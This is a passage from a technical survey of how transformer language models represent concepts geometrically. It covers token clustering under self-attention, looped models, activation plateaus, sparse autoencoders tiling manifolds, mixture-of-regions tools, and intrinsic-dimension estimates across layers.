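With two tokens, the cosine $c = x_1\cdot x_2$ changes at the rate

$$\dot c = \frac{2(1-c^2)}{1+e^{\beta(1-c)}}$$

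This is positive unless the tokens coincide or lie exactly opposite each other, so $c$ rises towards 1 and the tokens merge. Exactly opposite tokens stay where they are, but any small displacement makes them move towards each other. The speed depends heavily on β. For tokens at right angles, $c$ rises about 4,000 times more slowly at β = 9 than at β = 0.

In three or more dimensions, any number of tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, a theorem that Geshkovski and colleagues credit to earlier work. The set of arrangements in which all tokens coincide is an attractor in the strict sense because, as they also show, nearby arrangements converge to it exponentially fast.

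GPT-style models use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proved that, under causal masking with the identity as value matrix and any query and key matrices, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position from almost every initial arrangement. The first token never moves in this setting because it attends only to itself.

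These attractors have little to do with concepts. Hopfield's network stores its patterns in its connections, whereas here the starting tokens determine where the cluster forms. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by Geshkovski and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion for a related model without the sphere. Many language models put the same marker at the start of every text. If the causal theorem applied literally to these models, every token of every text would converge to that marker's position, and the representations of "Monday" and "Tuesday" would become indistinguishable.

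The clusters that form before the tokens finally merge look more useful. In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens gathered into seven clusters by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500, although by the theorem they must eventually merge. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* that tokens can remain near several clusters for an exponentially long time. A network of finite depth could therefore end with several clusters. These clusters aren't attractors, because the tokens eventually leave them. They also group tokens within one text, whereas a concept's region would have to group activations from different texts.

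### Why trained networks don't collapse

In a working language model, the trained weights must keep the activations at different positions from all collapsing to a single point. The final activation at each position determines the prediction there, so if all of them were equal, the model would predict the same next word after every word of the text.

The value matrix can do so directly. In the two-token example, changing it from the identity to its negative reverses the sign of $\dot c$, so the tokens repel each other. In ALBERT, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer, Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads whose value matrices have a negative leading eigenvalue. They expect such heads to spread tokens out but have not proved it.

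Trained MLPs can also separate clustered tokens. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, kept attention fixed and trained only simplified MLPs, with a penalty on large weights. They proved that in a deep, optimally trained network of this kind, the tokens cluster early and stay clustered through the middle layers, but can separate again near the end. The separation comes late because the penalty discourages using the MLPs except where separating the tokens improves the output, so it is mostly attention that moves the tokens for most of the depth. When the tokens started out clustered, one training step was enough to begin separating them.

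Trained models support this account only in part. In ALBERT XLarge, Geshkovski and colleagues saw the tokens of a Wikipedia paragraph cluster increasingly up to the 24th and last layer, and further when they ran the model for 48 layers. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) also reports clusters that persist in the deeper layers of a 24-layer model and of GPT-2. Trained weights therefore prevent total collapse but still allow a good deal of clustering, and the predicted escape isn't apparent in these models.

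Even with shared weights, tokens need not settle at fixed points. The proofs that they always do require special relations between the weight matrices that training does not impose. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, dropped those relations for three tokens in a plane. For some matrices, the tokens merged into a cluster that kept circling forever. Others gave strong numerical evidence of chaos, in which nearby states separate exponentially while staying within bounds. These systems can have strict attractors, but not ones that hold a concept at a fixed location.

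Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, instead gave each layer a different random value matrix, as in a network before training. In the limit of infinite depth, two tokens either merge or end up exactly opposite each other. With identical layers, the probability of ending up opposite would be zero, so giving each layer its own weights can remove the guarantee of a single cluster.

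### Models that do repeat their layers

Looped language models pass activations through the same block of layers many times, so they meet the requirement of repeatedly applying a single function. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on 256 mathematics problems and compared the activations on each loop with those after 128 loops. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point, and the activation followed the same cycle on every loop, like the two alternating layers above. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that tokens in Huginn didn't all settle together. Later tokens could settle before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the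 number of loops it needed.

The three models that settled also feed the input back in on every loop. Blayney and colleagues partly explain its effect with a linear approximation,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Be, \qquad x^*=(I-A)^{-1}Be$$

where $e$ represents the input and $x^*$ is the fixed point. The largest eigenvalue of $A$ was 0.48 in absolute value in the converted Llama model, well below the limit of 1 for an attractor, so ten loops would shrink a displacement to roughly a thousandth of its size or less. The approximation leaves out the nonlinear part of the block.

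The fixed point depends on $e$, so each text has its own. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design that encourages this dependence by starting the loop from random noise and supplying the text only through $e$. A fixed point can therefore be an attractor for one text without being an attractor for a concept. In the one-dimensional loop $x\to x/2+e$, the state approaches $2e$, so the states for texts with $e$ = 1 and $e$ = 1.1 approach different points, 2 and 2.2. For Monday to have an attractor, the loop would have to bring together the states for different texts about Monday. These experiments measure only whether the state for each text settles.

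Text generation repeats a function as well, because the same model runs again for each new token. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly changed a prompt's embeddings and followed the activations from one generated token to the next. The paths stayed bounded but separated in sudden jumps, which the researchers interpret as a sign of chaos.

### Plateaus and the directions of concepts

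The best evidence of anything like attraction in standard transformers is the activation plateau. If plateaus arise because the network corrects the interference that superposition causes, it should suppress this interference but preserve the concepts. A push along one concept's direction should then have more effect than an equal push along a mixture of two concepts' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction and tested for it in six language models.

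In their main experiment, they took activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B from 30 short pieces of web text. They turned each activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the median effect crosses a threshold, set at half the maximum effect of the less responsive direction in each pair. Call the angles for the two directions alone $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. For a mixture, let φ run from 0 degrees (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). The researchers fitted an exponent $p$ to

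$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

where α is the plateau-breaking angle for the mixture. If the two directions are equally effective and the mixture is even (φ = 45 degrees), this becomes

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1}=2^{\frac12-\frac1p}$$

With $p = 2$ the ratio is 1, so mixing makes no difference. With $p = 2.3$ it is 1.046, so the mixture has to go about 5% further. If the plateau ended at 40 degrees along each direction alone, it would end at about 42 degrees along the mixture. If the model had an independent threshold for each direction, the mixture would have to go 41% further.

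The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B and the extra push that the median implies for an even mixture.

| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| Most active sparse autoencoder entries | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
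| Differences between unmatched texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | −0.5% |

The concept directions came from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They covered 14 properties, including gender and sentiment, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The unmatched texts are the best control because the researchers averaged differences between real activations in the same way, but those differences shared no concept. The exponent for concepts also stayed above 2 in the other five models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of the effect.

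An exponent of 2 would not be enough for this kind of error correction, because the response would then be a quadratic function of the push. A quadratic function can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions, but superposition requires the network to favour many more directions than that.

A 5% difference is small, but interference usually comes from many concepts at once. If the same formula held for a push spread evenly over 100 equally effective concept directions, the push would have to be

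$$100^{\frac12-\frac1{2.3}}\approx1.35$$

times as large as a push along one of them. The experiments only mixed two directions, so this is an extrapolation.

The true exponent may also be higher. In a small artificial network with known concept directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones. Concept directions estimated from a few dozen prompts could easily be that far off. But a high exponent is not enough to identify a concept. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

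The results connect plateaus to particular directions, but the exponent describes only the edge of the plateau and doesn't show whether later layers move a displaced activation back.

### What could separate the explanations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two alternatives to error correction. The network may have learned a general robustness to small changes, or it may return activations to the manifold where natural ones lie, without treating any fixed direction as special.

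General robustness unrelated to concepts would give an exponent of about 2 for every direction, so it can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for most of the plateau, since the effect specific to concept directions is slight. Jaca and colleagues found that attention and MLPs amplify small changes to an activation, while rescaling and the residual connections (which carry the old activation forward) counteract this. Rescaling and residual connections work the same way for every concept.

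Pulling activations back to the manifold could also produce an exponent above 2. Natural text may contain many passages in Python and many about women, but fewer that combine the two. Moving along a mixture of the two directions would then lead further from natural activations than moving along either alone, and later layers might remove more of the change.

To separate the explanations, one could choose displacements for which they predict different results, make them equally large, and measure how much of each survives in later layers:

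| Displacement | Error correction | General robustness | Return to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one concept direction, away from natural activations | Mostly survives | Shrinks like the others | Mostly disappears |
| Along the manifold, spread over many concept directions | Mostly disappears | Shrinks like the others | Mostly survives |
| In a random direction | Mostly disappears | Shrinks like the others | Mostly disappears |

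A random displacement is the easiest to test, but unlike the displacements in the first two rows, it can't distinguish error correction from a return to the manifold.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after someone adds a steering vector, the component along that vector decays exponentially over later layers and the activation turns back towards its usual direction. The turn could happen without any correction, because later layers add similar vectors to the original and the altered activation, so a fixed difference between them has less and less effect on direction. That wouldn't explain why the component shrinks, but the layers might have converted the steering vector into changes in other directions. To find out whether the displacement had disappeared, researchers would have to measure the total distance between the two activations, not just the component along the steering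 vector.

Establishing that an activation lies off the manifold is harder. Natural activations occupy a small, irregular part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and no sample of text covers all of that part. Researchers could reasonably start with combinations of concepts that hardly ever occur together, provided they first check that the model doesn't produce similar activations for unusual but real text.

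## Whether the measuring tool decides the shape

Any claim that an activation lies on or off a manifold depends on how researchers found the manifold. PCA always returns straight directions, a spline always returns a curve, and many clustering methods return as many clusters as the user specifies. A sparse autoencoder rewrites every activation as a sum of directions, whatever shape the activations form, so its success is only weak evidence that concepts are directions. It can also describe a curve this way, though it often splits the curve into pieces.

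### What an autoencoder does to a circle

Consider a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Four dictionary entries can describe it: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The dictionary needs both signs because an entry's strength can't be negative. Alternatively, it could have *n* entries spaced evenly around the circle and write each point as a mixture of the two nearest. Both versions reproduce the circle perfectly, but many autoencoders also pay a penalty for the sum of the strengths. Averaged over the circle, that sum is

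$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.27 for four entries, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The penalty therefore rewards cutting the circle into ever shorter arcs, even though four entries already lose nothing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on such a circle and found that dozens of entries could keep lowering the loss, each covering a short arc.

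Bhalla and colleagues distinguish these two solutions. A dictionary *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries $S$ reproduces every point $x$ on it:

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

The group of entries that captures a manifold should be no larger than the number of dimensions of the flat set containing the manifold. (Two entries are enough for a circle if the autoencoder also adds a constant.) A dictionary *tiles* a manifold if its entries act as local detectors, each active on one part. Tiling can be shattering, in which neighbouring detectors are rarely active together, or dilution, in which many overlapping entries are active at every point. From the same activations, a researcher might conclude that the weekdays occupy a subspace if the dictionary captures them, or that they are seven separate concepts if it shatters them.

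### Forty-eight known manifolds and five dictionaries

To see which solution autoencoders learn, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces, Möbius strips, rolled-up sheets, helices, disks and line segments. Each activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. They trained dictionaries of 512 entries and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

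The dictionaries captured the manifolds best with around four active entries. With fewer, they used the same entries for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, they spread each manifold across redundant entries. The result depends on a setting the researcher picks, and in a real language model nobody knows how many concepts are active at a time.

They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. The standard design penalises the sum of the entries' strengths. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation, and BatchTopK does the same across a batch of activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

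None of the five captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions kept improving well after the number of entries matched the number of dimensions in a manifold's flat set, which is a sign of dilution. On the manifold of years, some entries responded to a year's last digit and others to its decade. A researcher could not have learned from any single entry that the years form a curve.

The designs also divided the plane of the weekdays differently, TopK into wedges and the standard design along straight lines. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences. An entry in a standard or JumpReLU autoencoder is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK entry is active only when its value is among the largest, so its region is closer to a cone. However, TopK uses the same number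 of entries for every activation, regardless of how many dimensions the concept has.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters. Standard and JumpReLU autoencoders had entries that matched a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) if a straight line could separate it from the others. For a cluster closer to the origin that no line could separate, the score never exceeded 0.5. In a second test on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK autoencoders brought the error for a cluster below 20% only when they could use more entries than the cluster had dimensions.

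Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, compares activations with learned locations instead of directions, and it matched both the easy and the hard cluster perfectly. In tests by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, however, a SpaDE dictionary explained only about 62% of the variance, while the other five designs each explained at least 84%. One possible reason is that locations can't be added together the way directions can. If a sentence can express any of seven weekdays and any of ten temperatures, a dictionary of directions needs about 17 entries, but a dictionary of locations needs 70, one for each combination. Hindupur and colleagues had studied only concepts that exclude each other, for which this problem doesn't arise.

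### Putting the pieces back together

Grouping entries that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail even for a perfectly captured circle, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, just as entries for unrelated concepts might be. Bhalla and colleagues instead group entries by when they are active. They set $s_i$ to 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit a model from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

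$$p(s)\propto\prod_i e^{h_i s_i}\;\prod_{i<j}e^{J_{ij}s_i s_j}$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ is active overall. Given the states of all the other entries, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if entries $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups entries with strong couplings of either sign.

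In a test on the top three entries for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, these couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to do so. The method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

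Nine entries is a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as a workaround. Regrouping also can't settle the dispute between the point and manifold views. Entries for seven unrelated categories would exclude each other just as entries for seven arcs of a circle do, so researchers still have to check how the activations in a group are arranged.

### Why two training runs disagree

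If a manifold has many equally good tilings, autoencoders initialized with different random numbers may learn different ones. Such differences are common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the entries recurred across random initializations.

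The same freedom exists when a dictionary captures a subspace. Suppose one run describes a three-dimensional subspace with three perpendicular directions, and another run's directions include one midway between those three. That direction has a cosine of 0.58 with each of them, so it would look new if we compared the dictionaries entry by entry, even though both describe the same subspace.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random start, and counted a dictionary entry as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable entries from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as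 those from another. In an artificial example with 80 unrelated directions and 20 confined to a plane, the unrelated directions recurred in almost every run, while those in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

So an unstable dictionary can describe a stable subspace. It is much less clear whether these subspaces contain curved concepts. The unstable entries in GPT-2 had an effective dimension equal to 59–65% of the available dimensions, far more than a circle of weekdays needs. They responded mainly to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore don't claim to have explained every unstable entry.

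Bhalla and colleagues provide more direct evidence for manifolds. They found that dictionaries of different designs had entries whose directions had little in common, yet the dictionaries responded in much the same way to points on one known manifold.

### Larger dictionaries may not find more concepts

Tiling could also waste most of a large dictionary. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and spending $n$ entries on a concept reduces its error in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in step with the number of entries, $N$. If β is smaller, finer tiling of common manifolds pays better than finding rare concepts, and

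$$\text{concepts found}\ \propto\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 25 times as many concepts. In a simulation where the most common concept was the only manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries found just 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. They measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the distance from the centre also varied, adding entries stopped improving the autoencoders after about two per dimension, as with the four entries for the circle. This is probably because a threshold on a weighted sum picks out a short arc only if all activations have the same length. A longer activation also crosses the thresholds of neighbouring entries. The weekday circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, which suggests that real manifolds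 may not use up many entries.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They infer values of 0.5 to 0.7 from dictionaries for Gemma 2 whose frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74. But in their formula that exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative. Few entries in these dictionaries were nearly parallel to another, so there is little sign of runaway tiling in them.

### Regions instead of directions

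Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a different assumption. Their tool, a mixture of factor analysers, divides activation space into $K$ overlapping regions, each with its own centre and low-dimensional variation:

$$x=\mu_k+W_k z+\epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions of variation within it, $z$ measures how far the activation has moved along each, and ε is noise. This combines the point view with a local version of the subspace view. The researchers fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

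Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others were broad, such as one for film genres. Larger concepts often covered several neighbouring regions. In a sample of regions, 61% had at least one of their three nearest neighbours on the same theme. A smooth curve would produce the same pattern, because a mixture of regions has to cut it into pieces.

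Shafran and colleagues compared the tools by testing how well each could isolate a piece of information, such as a city's continent, so that replacing it changed the model's answer accordingly. The fourth task is to isolate the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DBM and DAS learn from labelled examples which part of the activation matters. The autoencoder and the mixture find their components without labels, but DBM then selects among them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

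| Model and task | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
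| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on every task, though this may be partly because the researchers fitted the mixture to the benchmark's training prompts. A further test on Gemma is more informative about shape. When the researchers used only the centres of the regions, accuracy on the three geographical tasks hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. So a single model can encode one kind of information mostly in which region an activation falls in, and another mostly in where it lies within that region.

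Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered models better than adding an autoencoder's direction in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma, but prompting and a supervised method did better.

Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of the mixture's decomposition interpretable, compared with 29% for autoencoders. This gap is hard to interpret because the mixture has only two parts to judge, a centre and an offset, and the researchers used different tests for the two methods. They judged the offset by whether its neighbours shared a theme, and each autoencoder entry by whether an existing description fitted the text. Simplicity also limits how much a mixture explains, and one that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to Llama accounted for only about 55% of the variance.

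### Scoring rival shapes

A researcher who already suspects certain shapes can test them against each other. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. One first writes down the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ that a shape implies between every two values of a concept. For a circle, with each date expressed as a fraction of the year, this is

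$$d(y_i,y_j)=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|$$

The method then looks for a linear map $W$ from the activations to a few dimensions that reproduces these distances. It scores the shape by the error on activations it has not yet seen, known as stress:

$$\text{stress}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d(y_i,y_j)^2}$$

Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes, including lines, circles and clusters, fitted the representations of questions about time in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Dates fitted a circle best. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, which may partly reflect the logarithmic spacing of the examples. When the same kind of prompt asked who was born in a certain season, the representations at its last token formed clusters instead of a circle. In a separate test, cities fitted a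 sphere better than flat or cylindrical maps.

The winning shapes were largely the same across models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, but the margins were often small. For cities in Llama-3.2-3B, the sphere scored 2.29 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, and the runner-up scored 2.12. The researchers resampled their data 500 times to separate close competitors. Enough resampling can make a tiny difference statistically significant, so a clear winner in the ranking may fit only slightly better. The researchers also consider that a model may have several valid geometries for one concept.

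The centroids of the seven weekdays usually span six dimensions, so a freely chosen linear map can place them on a circle in any order, or on a line. A good fit to the centroids alone would therefore not be evidence for any particular shape or order, which is why the score on unseen activations matters.

### When two shapes count as the same

Researchers who disagree about a shape may also be making different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete unless it states which transformations leave the representation the same. A group is a set of such transformations that includes their combinations and inverses, and a group action specifies what each one does to the activations.

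Attention provides a small example. An attention head scores how relevant one position is to another by multiplying a query $q$ from the first with a key $k$ from the second. Suppose the keys for winter, spring, summer and autumn lie on a circle, at

$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(-1,0),\quad(0,-1)$$

Now multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10. Every product $q\cdot k$ stays the same, and so does everything the model writes. But the keys are now at

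$$(10,0),\quad(0,1),\quad(-10,0),\quad(0,-1)$$

Spring's nearest neighbour is now autumn, and PCA puts 99% of the variation on one direction. Someone who looked only at that direction would report a line from winter to summer.

The keys still span a plane, and a weighted sum can still separate winter from the other seasons. Both facts remain true under any invertible linear transformation, so the two versions are equally linear if "linear" means only this. If it also means that independent concepts lie at right angles, one version may be linear and the other not, because stretching can change angles. The table shows which facts hold after each kind of change.

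| Fact about the activations | Rotation or shift | Uniform change of size | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions they span around their average | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Angles between differences, nearest neighbours, main principal components | Survives | Survives | Can change |
| Distances, strength of a steering push | Survives | Changes | Can change |

The tools also differ in whether stretching the activations can change their results. An autoencoder measures its error in ordinary distance, so it could learn a different dictionary from stretched activations. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling fits its own linear map, which can undo the stretching, so it could return a circle for both sets of keys. PCA would suggest a line for the second set. The two results are compatible because supervised multi-dimensional scaling shows that the keys can be mapped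 to a circle, while PCA describes how they vary in the given coordinates.

This ambiguity affects queries and keys, and it persists in a weaker form in models that rotate them to encode word order. It doesn't affect the residual stream, where researchers found most of the curves. One could also object that a trained model has one set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model. According to the paper, this is true, but anyone who wants to claim more should check that the shape recurs across training runs.

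### What a claim about shape should survive

Random labels are the easiest control to run. In a test that mapped events by duration and starting day, supervised multi-dimensional scaling scored between 2.2 and 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones. The nonsense categories that produced convincing simplices were a similar control. An untrained network is another useful comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that the network learned the concept.

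To test whether a tool imposes the structure it finds, researchers can run it on synthetic activations that match the real ones but lack that structure. The Gaussian imitations from Finlayson and colleagues' study of barriers could be used for this. They have no separate clusters or curves, but a mixture fitted with 8,000 regions would still divide them into regions. The regions found in real activations would therefore count as evidence only if they fit unseen data or predicted the model's behaviour better than those found in the imitations.

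To test a claimed continuum, researchers should hold out whole values, not just some sentences about each value. For example, they could fit a circle to the activations for every day except Wednesday, then predict where Wednesday should lie. If the circle is only a curve drawn through seven unrelated points, the prediction should fail. Success would support the calendar order, but it wouldn't show that the positions between days mean anything.

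An intervention has to test the shape itself, not only the subspace that contains it. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the dimensions their method had found. Noise in as few as two dimensions lowered accuracy on questions about dates, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on those dimensions, but noise within a plane disturbs both a circle and a flat arrangement. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from one average to the next and saw the output change smoothly, but over such short distances a curve and a straight line are nearly the same. Comparing curved and straight steering paths between distant values is a stronger test, provided that both paths change the same dimensions.

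## How a concept's geometry changes from layer to layer

Researchers studied most of the shapes described so far each at a single layer they chose. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle at layer 7 of GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues studied it at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the manifold steering experiments used layer 28 of the same model. A concept's representation could keep its shape but point in a new direction at every layer, which would make a probe trained at one layer useless at another. It could also keep both its shape and its direction while the network adds other information, until the concept no longer determines which activations are close together.

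### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of coordinates needed to locate an activation within the set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it spans two directions. Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations.

The most common method, TwoNN, uses only the nearest neighbour, at distance $r_1$, and the second nearest, at distance $r_2$. Suppose activations cover a surface of dimension $d$ evenly, at least over short distances. The number of them within a distance $r$ then grows in proportion to $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the distance $r_2$, so the probability that it is closer than $r_2/m$ is $m^{-d}$. With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this means

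$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d},\qquad \hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}$$

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the second formula as the maximum likelihood estimate for $n$ activations. Half of the ratios exceed 2 along a curve, 1.41 on a sheet, 1.05 in 14 dimensions and 1.03 in 21 dimensions, so high estimates depend on very small differences in distance. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) instead fits a line to the logarithms and discards the largest tenth of the ratios, which reduces the influence of outliers. Another method, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 16th and the 32nd.

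These estimates describe a whole collection of activations, such as those at the last token of thousands of different texts. A collection with an estimated dimension of 14 can contain a one-dimensional circle of weekdays.

### A peak in the middle layers

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of a language model's activations peaks in the intermediate layers, and Cheng and colleagues later found the same. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) repeated the measurement on the last-token activations of 50,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long. The estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and peaked again near the end in the OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models. Each activation had more than 3,500 entries, and the estimated dimension was always orders of magnitude lower.

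The hump appears with other methods and other texts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found it with four different estimators. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* found it early in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, with the peak somewhat deeper in the network and a gradual decline after it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured dimension across all the tokens of a single prompt and found the peak in early to middle layers. Shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the dimension, which was also higher for prompts whose words the model predicted less well.

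It is less clear what these estimates measure. Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiments that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's activations. Not every rise should be taken literally anyway, because a smooth function can't turn a curve into a sheet. If the activations for entire texts lie on a surface of some dimension, the next layer can't give them a higher one. The dimension at a *single* position can rise, because attention brings in information from other positions. The agreement between four estimators doesn't answer Schulte's objection, since all four rely on distances to nearest neighbours and could share the same error. The hump is a reproducible change in how activations are spaced, but its height is a poor guide to how many coordinates the model uses.

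A different definition of dimension can even reverse the trend towards the output. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and measured the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. This ratio counts the flat directions over which the activations spread, so it is 2 for a circle. In Oskin's models it fell to about ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last. These models are much smaller than most of those in which others found the hump, so the two profiles aren't a direct comparison. They can coexist in one model, though, because a surface that bends through many directions has a high participation ratio and a low intrinsic dimension.

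### From exam subjects to answer letters

Doimo, Serra and colleagues examined what neighbouring activations have in common (*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024). They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer A, B, C or D. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with up to five solved examples. The researchers also fine-tuned models until they answered about as well without examples as the originals did with five.

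They looked for density peaks, which are places where activations are more crowded than in their surroundings. The density around an activation is

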